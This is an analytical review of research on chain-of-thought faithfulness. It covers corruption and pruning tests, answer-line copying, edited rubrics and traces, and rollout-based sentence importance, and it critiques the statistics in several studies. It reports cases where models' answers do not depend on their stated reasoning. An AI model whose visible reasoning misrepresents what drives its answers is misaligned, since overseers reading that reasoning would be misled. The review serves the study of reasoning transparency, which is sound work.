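Suppose a model works out in its chain of thought that a shop sold 24 boxes, then checks the figure by a different method. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives 24 a probability of 0.95 if the check is intact and 0.93 if it is corrupted. With the earlier steps corrupted, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The check's effect is therefore 0.02 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, and the score is their average, 0.21. A test of necessity alone would have measured only the 0.02 effect, and researchers might have concluded that the check was decorative.

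Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. Scores are very uneven across steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

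Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* reports a related failure in eleven frontier models. In roughly a fifth of trials, inserting an error into the reasoning left the answer unchanged, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. The model could therefore read the error, but it may have noticed and corrected it rather than ignored the step.

### Pruning the low-scoring steps

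If the score is right, deleting low-scoring steps should not reduce accuracy much. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains on MATH and asked the model to answer from the steps that were left. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

They then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 pruned chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures give a one-third reduction. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems not used in training, chains shrank by a fifth and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

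The training result is stronger evidence than the deletions that the missing text is unnecessary for finding the answer. A pruned chain may work because a step that states the answer survived the pruning. The trained model wrote its shorter chains from scratch, so it evidently did not need the missing text. Neither result rules out that the original model used the steps when it wrote them.

### The cut-off and the forced answer

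The share of steps counted as decorative depends on the cut-off of 0.005 (half a percentage point of probability), and one of the paper's own experiments suggests that this cut-off is too low. Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that separated steps scoring zero from steps with higher scores. When the higher-scoring steps were all below 0.03, pushing the model along that direction had almost no effect. They infer that the model treats these steps much like those that score zero. If so, the true share of decorative steps would be larger.

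But a probability scale can also hide real effects when the model is nearly certain. If corrupting a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9999 to 0.997, the odds fall thirtyfold, but the necessity effect is only 0.0029. If the sufficiency effect is zero, the score is below 0.002 and the step would count as decorative.

Forcing the answer straight after the step under test is a more serious problem, because early in a chain the model often cannot yet give the final answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model progressively longer parts of correct GSM8K solutions. It answered correctly 5% of the time after one step, 27% after two, 53% after three, 77% after four and 99% with the complete solution. If a model has almost no chance of giving the answer after the first step, corrupting that step can hardly lower the probability further. So the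 step may score close to zero even if every later step builds on it. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues find higher average scores towards the end of a chain.

Corrupting the earlier steps can also fail to weaken them. In one example from the paper, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Corrupting the check changes the model's confidence by less than a trillionth when the earlier steps are corrupted too. But the procedure changes only numbers in those steps, and they already end with "cot x". The corrupted steps probably still contained the answer, which would explain why the model did not need the check.

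Zhao and colleagues corrupt numerical steps by shifting their numbers, but delete steps that have no numbers to shift. The necessity effects of the two kinds of step are therefore not directly comparable, because one is measured by corrupting the step and the other by removing it.

### The reasoning horizon

A related line of work asks how far along the chain a step can still affect the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, cut everything after it, and measured the loss of confidence. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

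```
margin = logit of the correct answer − logit of the strongest wrong answer

loss   = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|
```

They also divide each margin by a constant for the model, but it cancels in the second line. A loss of 100 means the model no longer prefers the correct answer. A negative loss means the corruption made the model more confident in that answer.

The reasoning horizon is the position, excluding the first step, at which corruption causes the greatest average loss. Ye and colleagues place it at 70–85% of the chain's length and conclude that later steps contribute little and could in principle be cut. They tested three models on three tasks, with 100 examples of each:

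| Task and number of steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets (12) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA, logical deduction (16) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

The average is 82%, but only three of the nine results fall between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, two models have their horizon at the last step, so there are no later steps that could be useless.

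It is also unclear what the peak represents. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss at a step could mean either that the model does not rely on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough. For instance, once a chain contains "9 × 2 = 18", the model can still use the 18 even if a later sentence contains an error. The horizon may therefore mark where the result first appears rather than where the model's reasoning ends.

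The differences between models are more informative than the horizon. On PrOntoQA, corrupting the steps reduced DeepSeek-Coder's margin by 84% on average and Llama's by 21%, although both models answered every clean example correctly. Gemma was right 99% of the time, but corruption increased its margin by 52%, so its answers on this task did not depend on the steps being correct.

### Tests that detect where the answer appears

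Garcia argues that many corruption tests measure whether the model can copy a stated answer, not whether it reasons. Chains used in such tests often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The model can still copy the 24 if a researcher corrupts only an early step, but not if the researcher corrupts the end. The final steps will then look crucial even if all the reasoning took place in earlier steps.

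To test this, Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third of GSM8K solutions, with and without the answer line, and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B.

| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line, corrupting the final third caused a 76-point loss. Without it, the loss was 4 points, a 19-fold reduction, and the middle third became the most sensitive part. The ratio is imprecise because its denominator is so small. The 95% interval for the 4-point loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 11-fold to 95-fold. The reported p-value of 0.022 tests only whether the 4-point loss differs from zero. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 76-point loss comes from 100 questions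 or 300. Even so, the drop from 76 points to 4 is far too large to be noise.

But removing a line can itself affect the model's answers. In some versions, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, which led a 7-billion-parameter model to put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers to uncorrupted chains. A blander sentence mostly fixed this, but the model was still much less accurate than with the answer line.

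Another of Garcia's experiments varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia rightly concludes that the answer line dominates, but the reasoning still matters when the answer line is wrong. In that case, correct reasoning raises the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. When the answer line is correct, the same change in the reasoning adds only 5 points because there is almost nothing left to gain. A researcher who tested only with correct answer lines would greatly underestimate how much the model can use the reasoning.

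Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found the same masking in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 7.6% of the time when given correct steps followed by a wrong final number, and 10.6% of the time with no chain at all. When Liu cut the chain before the answer first appeared, leaving no final number to copy, the model was right 39.9% of the time. The model could use the steps, but it didn't when it had a final number to copy.

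The copying depends on how the number is presented. The same model copied a wrong number 89% of the time after "the answer is" but only 21% of the time after "Note:". Liu also found that when the models wrote their own chains without interference, the final answer matched the last number in the chain at least 96% of the time overall, and over 90% of the time when the answer was wrong.

### Conflicting answers in larger models

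Garcia's most direct test gives a model correct reasoning that ends with a wrong answer line, and counts how often the model repeats the wrong answer. Some runs used a more forceful wrong ending than others, so the results fall into two columns:

| Model | Follows the standard wrong ending | Follows the forceful wrong ending |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | not reported | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
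| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 98% | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | not reported | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | not reported |

Within the Qwen 2.5 family and with the same wording, the rate falls from 59% to 6% to 1% as model size increases. The paper sometimes describes a decline from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 32 billion, but those figures come from different wordings. The 100% also includes answers that match the wrong number except for a minus sign. Counting only exact matches lowers it to 30%, although the model never gave the correct answer by either count.

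The decline with size is still convincing, even though the 32-billion-parameter model could answer 30% of the questions without any chain, which might have protected it from the wrong ending. On the 70 questions it could not answer without a chain, it was still right 93% of the time and followed the wrong ending only once, so it must have worked from the steps. Garcia did not test anything larger, so the results give no direct evidence about frontier models.

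When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. Instruction tuning does not seem to cause models to follow wrong endings, since the version without it did so 90% of the time. The source of the reasoning also makes little difference. The 3-billion-parameter model followed a wrong ending 69% of the time after its own reasoning, about as often as after reasoning it had not written.

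Liu's results look different at 7 to 8 billion parameters, where the models rejected a wrong final number at least 70% of the time. This may be because Liu added the wrong number after the correct answer and left both in the chain, so the model could use either, while Garcia replaced the correct answer.

### Garcia's three checks

Garcia proposes that any study based on corrupting a chain should do three things:

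1. Ask the question without the chain. If the model does about as well, its resistance to corruption says nothing about how it uses the chain.
2. Record where each chain states its final answer.
3. Corrupt the early, middle and late parts separately, and report all the results.

These checks can reveal that answer placement might be a problem, but they can't measure its effect. To measure it, Garcia recommends repeating the whole experiment with the answer line removed and comparing the two patterns. The replacement sentence needs its own test on uncorrupted chains, as the minus signs show.

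### Which earlier results this affects

Garcia presents one experiment as a rerun of the protocol from Lanham and colleagues, but changed steps in place and kept the text after them. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including any statement of the answer, so a leftover answer line cannot explain why mistakes had so little effect on ARC Easy in their study. It cannot explain the low early-answering scores either, because the model gave the same answer after the researchers had removed the part of the chain that stated it.

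High scores are harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in the final steps, which is why they paraphrased only the opening of each chain. Suppose that, in the earlier four-sentence example, the match rate stays at 40% until the last sentence and then jumps to 100%. The area over the curve would be 0.53, higher than the 0.35 for a chain in which the match rate rises gradually. Yet the last sentence might only state a result that the third had already made obvious. AQuA's score of 0.44 still shows that the answer often depended on the chain, but not which sentences it depended on.

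The comparison between model sizes is also still a valid measure of how much each model depends on the text, because it was made by removing the whole chain and involves no claim about position.

Claims about the importance of particular positions are much more doubtful. If a study kept a correct answer line and found that corrupting early steps had no effect, copying that line is an obvious explanation, at least for models of up to about 14 billion parameters. The same applies to a finding that the last steps matter most. Copying may also explain the reasoning horizon, since Ye and colleagues did not separate the step that computes a result from the first appearance of that result.

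The True-Thinking Score is measured by forcing an answer immediately after the step under test, so the model cannot copy the answer from a later line. But if an earlier line already states the answer, the step under test can look decorative, and a step that merely states the answer can receive a high score. Such a step does affect the output, but calling it "true thinking" overstates its role.

Other tests by Garcia suggest that the models were still working through the problem as they wrote. Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter model at various points in its own solutions. It could give the correct answer 2% of the time after the first step, 27% after the third, and 56% when it finished. Garcia also built 60 problems whose solutions introduce the important quantities early and never restate the answer at the end. For Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, corrupting the first third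 of these solutions cut accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the final third cut it only to 70%. The first third contained the quantities but not the answer, so the model must have been calculating from what it read.

A step can matter while the model is reasoning even if corrupting it afterwards doesn't change the answer. The clearest case is a step that checks an earlier result. If the check succeeds, corrupting it may not change the answer the model gives when made to answer immediately, because the model can copy the result from an earlier line. But if the check had failed, the model might have gone back and found a different answer. A test can detect this influence only if the model can continue reasoning after the change.

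## Edits whose correct consequence is known in advance

A changed answer is weak evidence that a step drives the output if almost any disturbance could have changed it. In the television question from the 2023 tests, the model's new answer did not match its altered reasoning. Lanham and colleagues observe that the model often picks the closest option when its reasoning reaches a figure that is not among the options, so the edited reasoning probably did lead to the new answer. But their score would have been the same if the edit had disrupted the reasoning and the model had picked a different answer at random.

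In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning. They leave out items where the argument agrees with the model's original position, because unrelated factors could then explain any change. They still count a switch to a third answer, which the argument doesn't support, as evidence of influence.

A stricter test specifies in advance which answer the edit should produce. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out every digit and carry. They replaced one number in the working with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They counted an edit as successful only if the output matched the result of using the new number in the rest of the calculation. For example, changing a carry from 2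 to 4 changed the model's result for 8493 × 7 from 59451 to 59471, as predicted.

Of 9,999 such edits, 7,383 succeeded. An edit that only disrupted the model would almost never lead to the exact product, so these successes are strong evidence that the model used the altered numbers. In 1,291 of the failures, the model took a shortcut, such as copying the whole number when multiplying by 1 and ignoring the altered digit. In another 767, it added the partial results incorrectly. Counting all changed answers would have mixed many of these addition errors with the successes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies the same idea to hidden states and counts predicted answers separately from other changes.

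### A fixed rule from the step to the decision

Free-form reasoning rarely allows such exact predictions. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four tasks in which a model fills in a structure and a fixed rule derives the decision from it. The paper tests twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Input | Structure the model writes | Edit | Decision |
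|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's chemistry answer | True/False rubric | Flip an entry | Score |
| AVeriTeC | A claim with evidence | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | Flip an answer | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A claim about a table | A formal query | Swap a column or operator | True or false |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and a call to it | A trace of variable values, line by line | Change a value | Return value |

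The model first writes both the structure and the decision. The researchers then edit the structure, present it as the model's own writing, and ask only for the decision, keeping the input in the model's context throughout. If the original structure was right, they put an error into it, and if it was wrong, they replace it with the correct one.

An invented rubric with weights shows what the prediction adds:

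| Rubric item | Weight | Model's mark | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the right law | 3 | True | True |
| Shows the working | 2 | True | False |
| Gives the units | 2 | False | False |
| Rounds correctly | 1 | True | True |
| **Score** | | **6** | **4** |

A model that follows the edited rubric should give 4. If it still gives 6, the edit had no effect on the score. If it gives 5, something changed, but the model did not apply the rule to the rubric it was shown. It may have added wrongly, or it may have compromised between the rubric and its own reading of the student's answer. A test that only looks for a change would treat 4 and 5 alike. (The RiceChem prompt is simpler, since it sets the score equal to the number of items marked True.)

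### The two scores

Let C be the rule, M the model's structure and Y the model's decision. M\* is the edited structure, and Y\* is the decision the model gives when given M\*.

```
self-consistency    = share of items where C(M) = Y
strong faithfulness = share of items where C(M) = Y and C(M*) = Y*
```

Suppose a model grades ten answers. Its score matches its own rubric for eight answers, the edited rubric for six, and both for five. Self-consistency is then 0.8, and strong faithfulness, which requires both matches, is 0.5. Somov and colleagues treat the gap of 0.3 as a sign that the model looks consistent but ignores edits.

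An example can fail the strong score even though the model followed the edit. In one of the paper's RiceChem examples, a model marked four rubric items True but gave a score of 6. When its rubric was replaced with the correct one, which had two True items, the model gave 2. The paper presents this as a successful correction, but the example fails the strong score because the original 6 did not match the original rubric.

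### What the gaps measure

Somov and colleagues report average gaps of 21 points on RiceChem, 48 on AVeriTeC and 10 on TabFact in their main results, which cover eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their appendix, which covers all twelve models, the gaps average 18 points on RiceChem and 24 on AVeriTeC. The added models do not explain the smaller AVeriTeC gap, because the original eight average only 20 points there in the appendix. The true size of that gap is therefore uncertain. Somov and colleagues conclude from these results that the structures are "influential context" and not reliable causes of the decision.

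But the gap can never be negative, and ordinary carelessness is enough to make it positive. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly to 85% of rubrics, edited or not, and its errors fall at random. It will match both times in only 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of cases. The gap is then 13 points even though the edit made the model no less consistent. The match rate after the edit, which the appendix also gives, helps to separate the two explanations:

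| Model and benchmark | Match before | Match after | Match both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, RiceChem | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3 32B, AVeriTeC | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-3 4B, TabFact | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B, CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

On RiceChem, the 32-billion-parameter model behaved much like the careless model. Across all twelve models, the average match rate on RiceChem fell only from 63% to 58%, so most of the 18-point gap there probably comes from errors unrelated to the edit. On AVeriTeC, the average fell from 70% to 55%. On code traces, the fall from 0.74 to 0.16 is far too large for carelessness to explain, so Qwen3-235B mostly did not answer from the edited trace.

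The TabFact figures are hard to interpret. Guessing true or false would match the query's result about half the time, so a rate of 0.29 suggests that many of the model's own queries did not run. The correct queries that the researchers substituted do run, which may be why the match rate rises after the edit.

Knowing the correct result of an edit also helps less when the output has only two possible values, as with verdicts on AVeriTeC and TabFact, because any change is then the predicted one. Only RiceChem scores and CRUXEval return values can show whether a model followed the edit or was confused by it.

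### Corrupting edits and correcting edits

Models tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one, most clearly on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, several models followed both kinds about equally often, and on TabFact, which kind they followed more often varied by model. Somov and colleagues infer that models are often easier to disrupt than to correct.

However, the two kinds of edit are tested on different items, because errors go into structures the model got right and corrections go into structures it got wrong, which are probably harder. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this kind of selection matters. They edited arithmetic problems for which a program can recompute the exact answer. They also made placebo edits that should leave the answer unchanged, a control that Somov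 and colleagues' protocol lacks. The GLM-5.3 model followed edits 7.4 points more often on the problems it had answered correctly than on all problems together.

The size of such a difference follows from a short formula. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit, and C be 1 if the original answer was correct:

```
rate among correct items − rate among all items = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)
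```

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly and follows the edit on 48 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. The rate of following the edit is then 80% among the correctly answered problems and 68% overall. The covariance between answering correctly and following the edit is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing it by 0.60 gives the 12-point difference between the two rates.

Pan and Pan attribute 42.8% of GLM-5.3's difference to the number of editable operations in a problem, a rough measure of difficulty. They recommend scoring every item whenever the correct consequence can be computed. A fairer test of the asymmetry would give the model a right and a wrong structure for the same item and see which it follows more often.

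### Handing the rule to a tool

A model might fail to follow an edited rubric because it cannot add up the entries. Somov and colleagues therefore had the models pass the structure to an external tool that applies the rule, and counted the tool's result as the model's decision. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

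Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty applying the rule. For CRUXEval they conclude the opposite, that capable models had been bypassing the trace and computing the answer from the code. The tool result is consistent with both explanations. With a tool, the input can affect the decision only through what the model passes to the tool, so a model scores well by copying the structure it was given. It could do that whether it had previously failed at the arithmetic or ignored the structure.

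Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval when the models had to use the tool, but it barely changed on RiceChem. Some of the loss may come from badly formatted tool calls. The loss is also what one would expect if the models had been bypassing their structures, using the input to make up for mistakes in them. The tool prevents this, so the decision depends on the structure. That helps a person who wants corrections to a rubric to take effect, but it also carries the rubric's errors into the decision.

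### Stronger instructions and training

The standard prompt includes no warning that someone might edit the structure. Somov and colleagues tried a version with this warning and an instruction to give the structure priority over the input. They also tried a more forceful version that calls the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They found the effects limited and inconsistent. With the forceful version, Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC.

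Their full results are more favourable to prompting than this suggests. On AVeriTeC, the forceful prompt raised the strong score from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. These models could evidently follow an edited checklist, and often did so once the prompt specified which source to rely on. Qwen3-235B's score dropped to 0.01 on the same benchmark, but its self-consistency and accuracy also fell to almost zero, so it had probably stopped giving verdicts in the required format. No instruction helped it on code traces, where it matched the edited trace 15% to 17% of the time under all three prompts.

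Somov and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that followed an edited structure over the one that kept the original decision. Qwen-3 8B's strong score on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.73, the largest gain they report, but its self-consistency also rose, from 0.63 to 0.86. Of the items that matched before the edit, 83% still matched afterwards without the training and 85% with it, so the model had mainly become better at scoring any rubric. On AVeriTeC, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% while its strong score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Llama-3.1 8B gained three points or fewer on three benchmarks. It gained 12 points on CRUXEval, but with a standard deviation of 14 across three training runs.

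### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues base their protocol on the front-door criterion, which comes from Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. It allows a researcher to estimate the effect of X on Y without an experiment, even if a hidden factor influences both. Pearl's example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and cancer (Y), with a gene that might cause both the craving and the disease. If the criterion holds, the effect of setting X to x is:

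```
P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)
```

One of the conditions is that M intercepts every directed path from X to Y. As *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains, this rules out any direct effect of X on Y. In these experiments, the student's answer or the Python code is still in the prompt when the model makes its decision, so a direct path is available. The experiments are meant to test whether the model uses that path, which can't be done with a method that assumes it doesn't.

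The mistaken appeal to the criterion doesn't affect the measurements, because the experiments don't need it. Its formula estimates the effect of X when researchers can only observe, whereas Somov and colleagues set M themselves and keep the prompt fixed.

### When a model is right to ignore an edit

The direct path also lets a model detect that an edited structure is false. One of the paper's CRUXEval examples is a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace correctly records y = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7 and expect 14. But the task is to simulate the code, which is still in the prompt and returns 8, so a model that gives the program's correct output fails the test.

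A model that does not follow a false edit may still have relied on its trace in the original run. It could read its answer from the trace whenever the trace looks sound, and go back to the code only when something is wrong. Failure to follow the edit therefore shows only that the model can reach the answer another way, not that it did so before the edit. This objection applies especially to AVeriTeC, where the models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 59% when they had to fill one in.

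Models appear to treat inserted errors differently from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On GSM8K questions, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases although the visible reasoning stayed wrong. In unaltered runs, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer at most 1.9% of the time. Among just the unaltered runs with wrong reasoning, about 5% to 11% ended in a right answer.

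Question difficulty may explain some of that contrast. A model's own errors often occur on questions it cannot answer, while the inserted errors mostly went into reasoning about questions it could. Phan and colleagues also hid the question, leaving the model only the corrupted reasoning, and the pattern persisted. The model must then have read the reasoning and repaired it, though it did not necessarily recognise the error as tampering. When *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) asked models to report edits to their reasoning partway through, they did only modestly better than chance, and sometimes worse.

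Researchers can limit the problem by choosing tasks that the model cannot do without the step. Zhu and colleagues used multiplication because their model failed on the larger problems when it had to answer directly. Correcting edits offer another check, because a model is wrong to reject a true rubric in favour of its own false one. Many models followed correcting edits even less often than false ones, so correct rejection cannot explain all the failures that Somov and colleagues found.

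## Regenerating everything after the altered point

Making a model answer immediately shows what it can conclude from the text so far. A plan contains no conclusion yet, so its influence appears only if the model goes on to carry it out. To measure that influence, researchers generate many complete continuations, called rollouts, from just before a sentence and many from just after it, then compare the final answers.

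*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to long chains of thought. Its main example is the question of how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, but leading zeros do not count, so the first 6 (0110) contributes only three bits and the other four digits contribute 16. The tempting wrong answer is 20, which comes from counting four bits for all five digits.

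The model's reasoning first leads toward an answer of 20. The share of rollouts that reach 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, even though sentence 12 mentions that a leading zero might matter. The share rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the idea of converting the number to decimal. The model then computes the decimal value, 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits.

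Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal the change, because the only answer in the text at that point is 20 and the model has not yet converted anything. The True-Thinking Score has the same weakness early in a chain.

Forced answers are better suited to finding when a model could stop reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step. Models typically switched from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. But the decision that led to an answer may come long before the step where the answer becomes available.

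### Measuring the difference between two sets of rollouts

Bogdan and colleagues compare the two sets of final answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, then:

```
D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )
```

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose 70% of rollouts without the sentence give the answer 20 and 30% give 19, while 20% of rollouts with the sentence give 20 and 80% give 19. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8), or 0.58 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53, so the order matters.

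The simplest version of the measure, resampling importance, uses every rollout that starts just before the sentence. But the model often writes the same thing again. For example, Bogdan and colleagues list "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" as one alternative to sentence 13, and it also led to the right answer. A rollout that begins this way doesn't show what happens without the plan.

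Counterfactual importance therefore discards replacements that mean nearly the same as the original. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and a replacement counts only if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median similarity in the paper's data.

```
resampling importance     = D( answers after any replacement ‖ answers after the original )
counterfactual importance = D( answers after a different replacement ‖ answers after the original )
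```

A hypothetical example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose rollouts are right 80% of the time after a certain plan. When the model rewrites the plan sentence, 60% of the rewrites are paraphrases that work equally well. The other 40% say something else, and rollouts that follow them are right only 20% of the time. Without the filter, accuracy after a rewrite is 56%, a drop of 24 points. With the filter, it is 20%, a drop of 60 points.

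Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) prove in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that, in general, for such differences, the filtered effect equals the unfiltered effect divided by the probability that the model writes something else, here 24/0.4 = 60. The rule implies that resampling importance underestimates the effect of sentences that the model tends to repeat, since repeats make the two sets of rollouts more alike. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that it may overestimate their effect.

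The filter also leaves fewer rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain. Noise also pushes the score upwards, because the divergence can never be negative. Two batches of 100 rollouts from the same two-answer distribution will have an average divergence of about 0.01, or roughly 0.05 if one batch has only ten.

Du and colleagues object that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a step makes an answer more or less likely, and that it also rises when probability moves between irrelevant answers. They instead measure a step's "advantage", the change in the probability of a chosen outcome, such as the model's original answer.

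### Which kinds of sentence mattered

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. They sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence in these 20 chains and had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function.

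Calculations appeared to matter most when measured with forced answers. Counterfactual importance instead ranked plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake") above calculations and recalled facts, probably because an earlier plan often already determines the next calculation. Noise from the filter is unlikely to explain this ranking, because calculations had fewer different replacements than plans or backtracking, which should have inflated the scores for calculations.

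The ranking also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on the same ten problems. The 20 chains contain almost 2,900 sentences, but sentences from the same problem are not independent, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten. The ranking applies to problems that the model solves only some of the time, because no sentence can change the outcome much if the model always solves the problem.

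Du and colleagues provide a broader comparison, with 180 questions from six mathematics benchmarks and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the model's original answer by more than 10 percentage points, and they require 95% confidence that it does. Their results match only part of the earlier ranking:

| Setting | Kinds of step most often consequential |
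|---|---|
| Correct answers, Qwen3 without extended thinking | Uncertainty and self-checking |
| Correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B with extended thinking | Calculation and uncertainty |
| Incorrect answers, either mode | Stating the final answer |

Backtracking ranks high in both studies. Planning does not rank first in any of these settings, and stating the final answer, which ranked last in *Thought Anchors*, ranks first when the model is wrong. With extended thinking, uncertainty ranks first on two sets of competition problems and calculation ranks first on easier school problems. The studies differ in model size, in how they divide the text and in whether they filter replacements, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the different rankings. The missing filter poorly explains why calculations rank high, because leaving out the filter should dilute their effect more than that of plans.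 The importance of backtracking on hard mathematics therefore looks fairly robust, but the rest of the ranking may not hold for other models or tasks.

### Cost and noise

The average chain in *Thought Anchors* had 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, one chain needs about 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout regenerates half the chain on average, or about 2,100 tokens, the total is about 30 million tokens per chain and 600 million for all 20 chains. The true total depends on how long the new continuations were and how many sentences Bogdan and colleagues left out once the answer had settled. Each batch is used twice, since rollouts from just after one sentence are also rollouts from just before the next.

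Even 100 rollouts per batch are too few to detect small changes reliably. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two batches of 50 can reliably detect only changes of at least 28 percentage points when the outcome occurs half the time. By the same formula, batches of 100 can detect a change of 20 points, and detecting a change of 10 points takes about 392 rollouts per batch.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirmed that most of the jaggedness in such curves is sampling noise. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The error fell with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With hundreds of rollouts at each point, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps.

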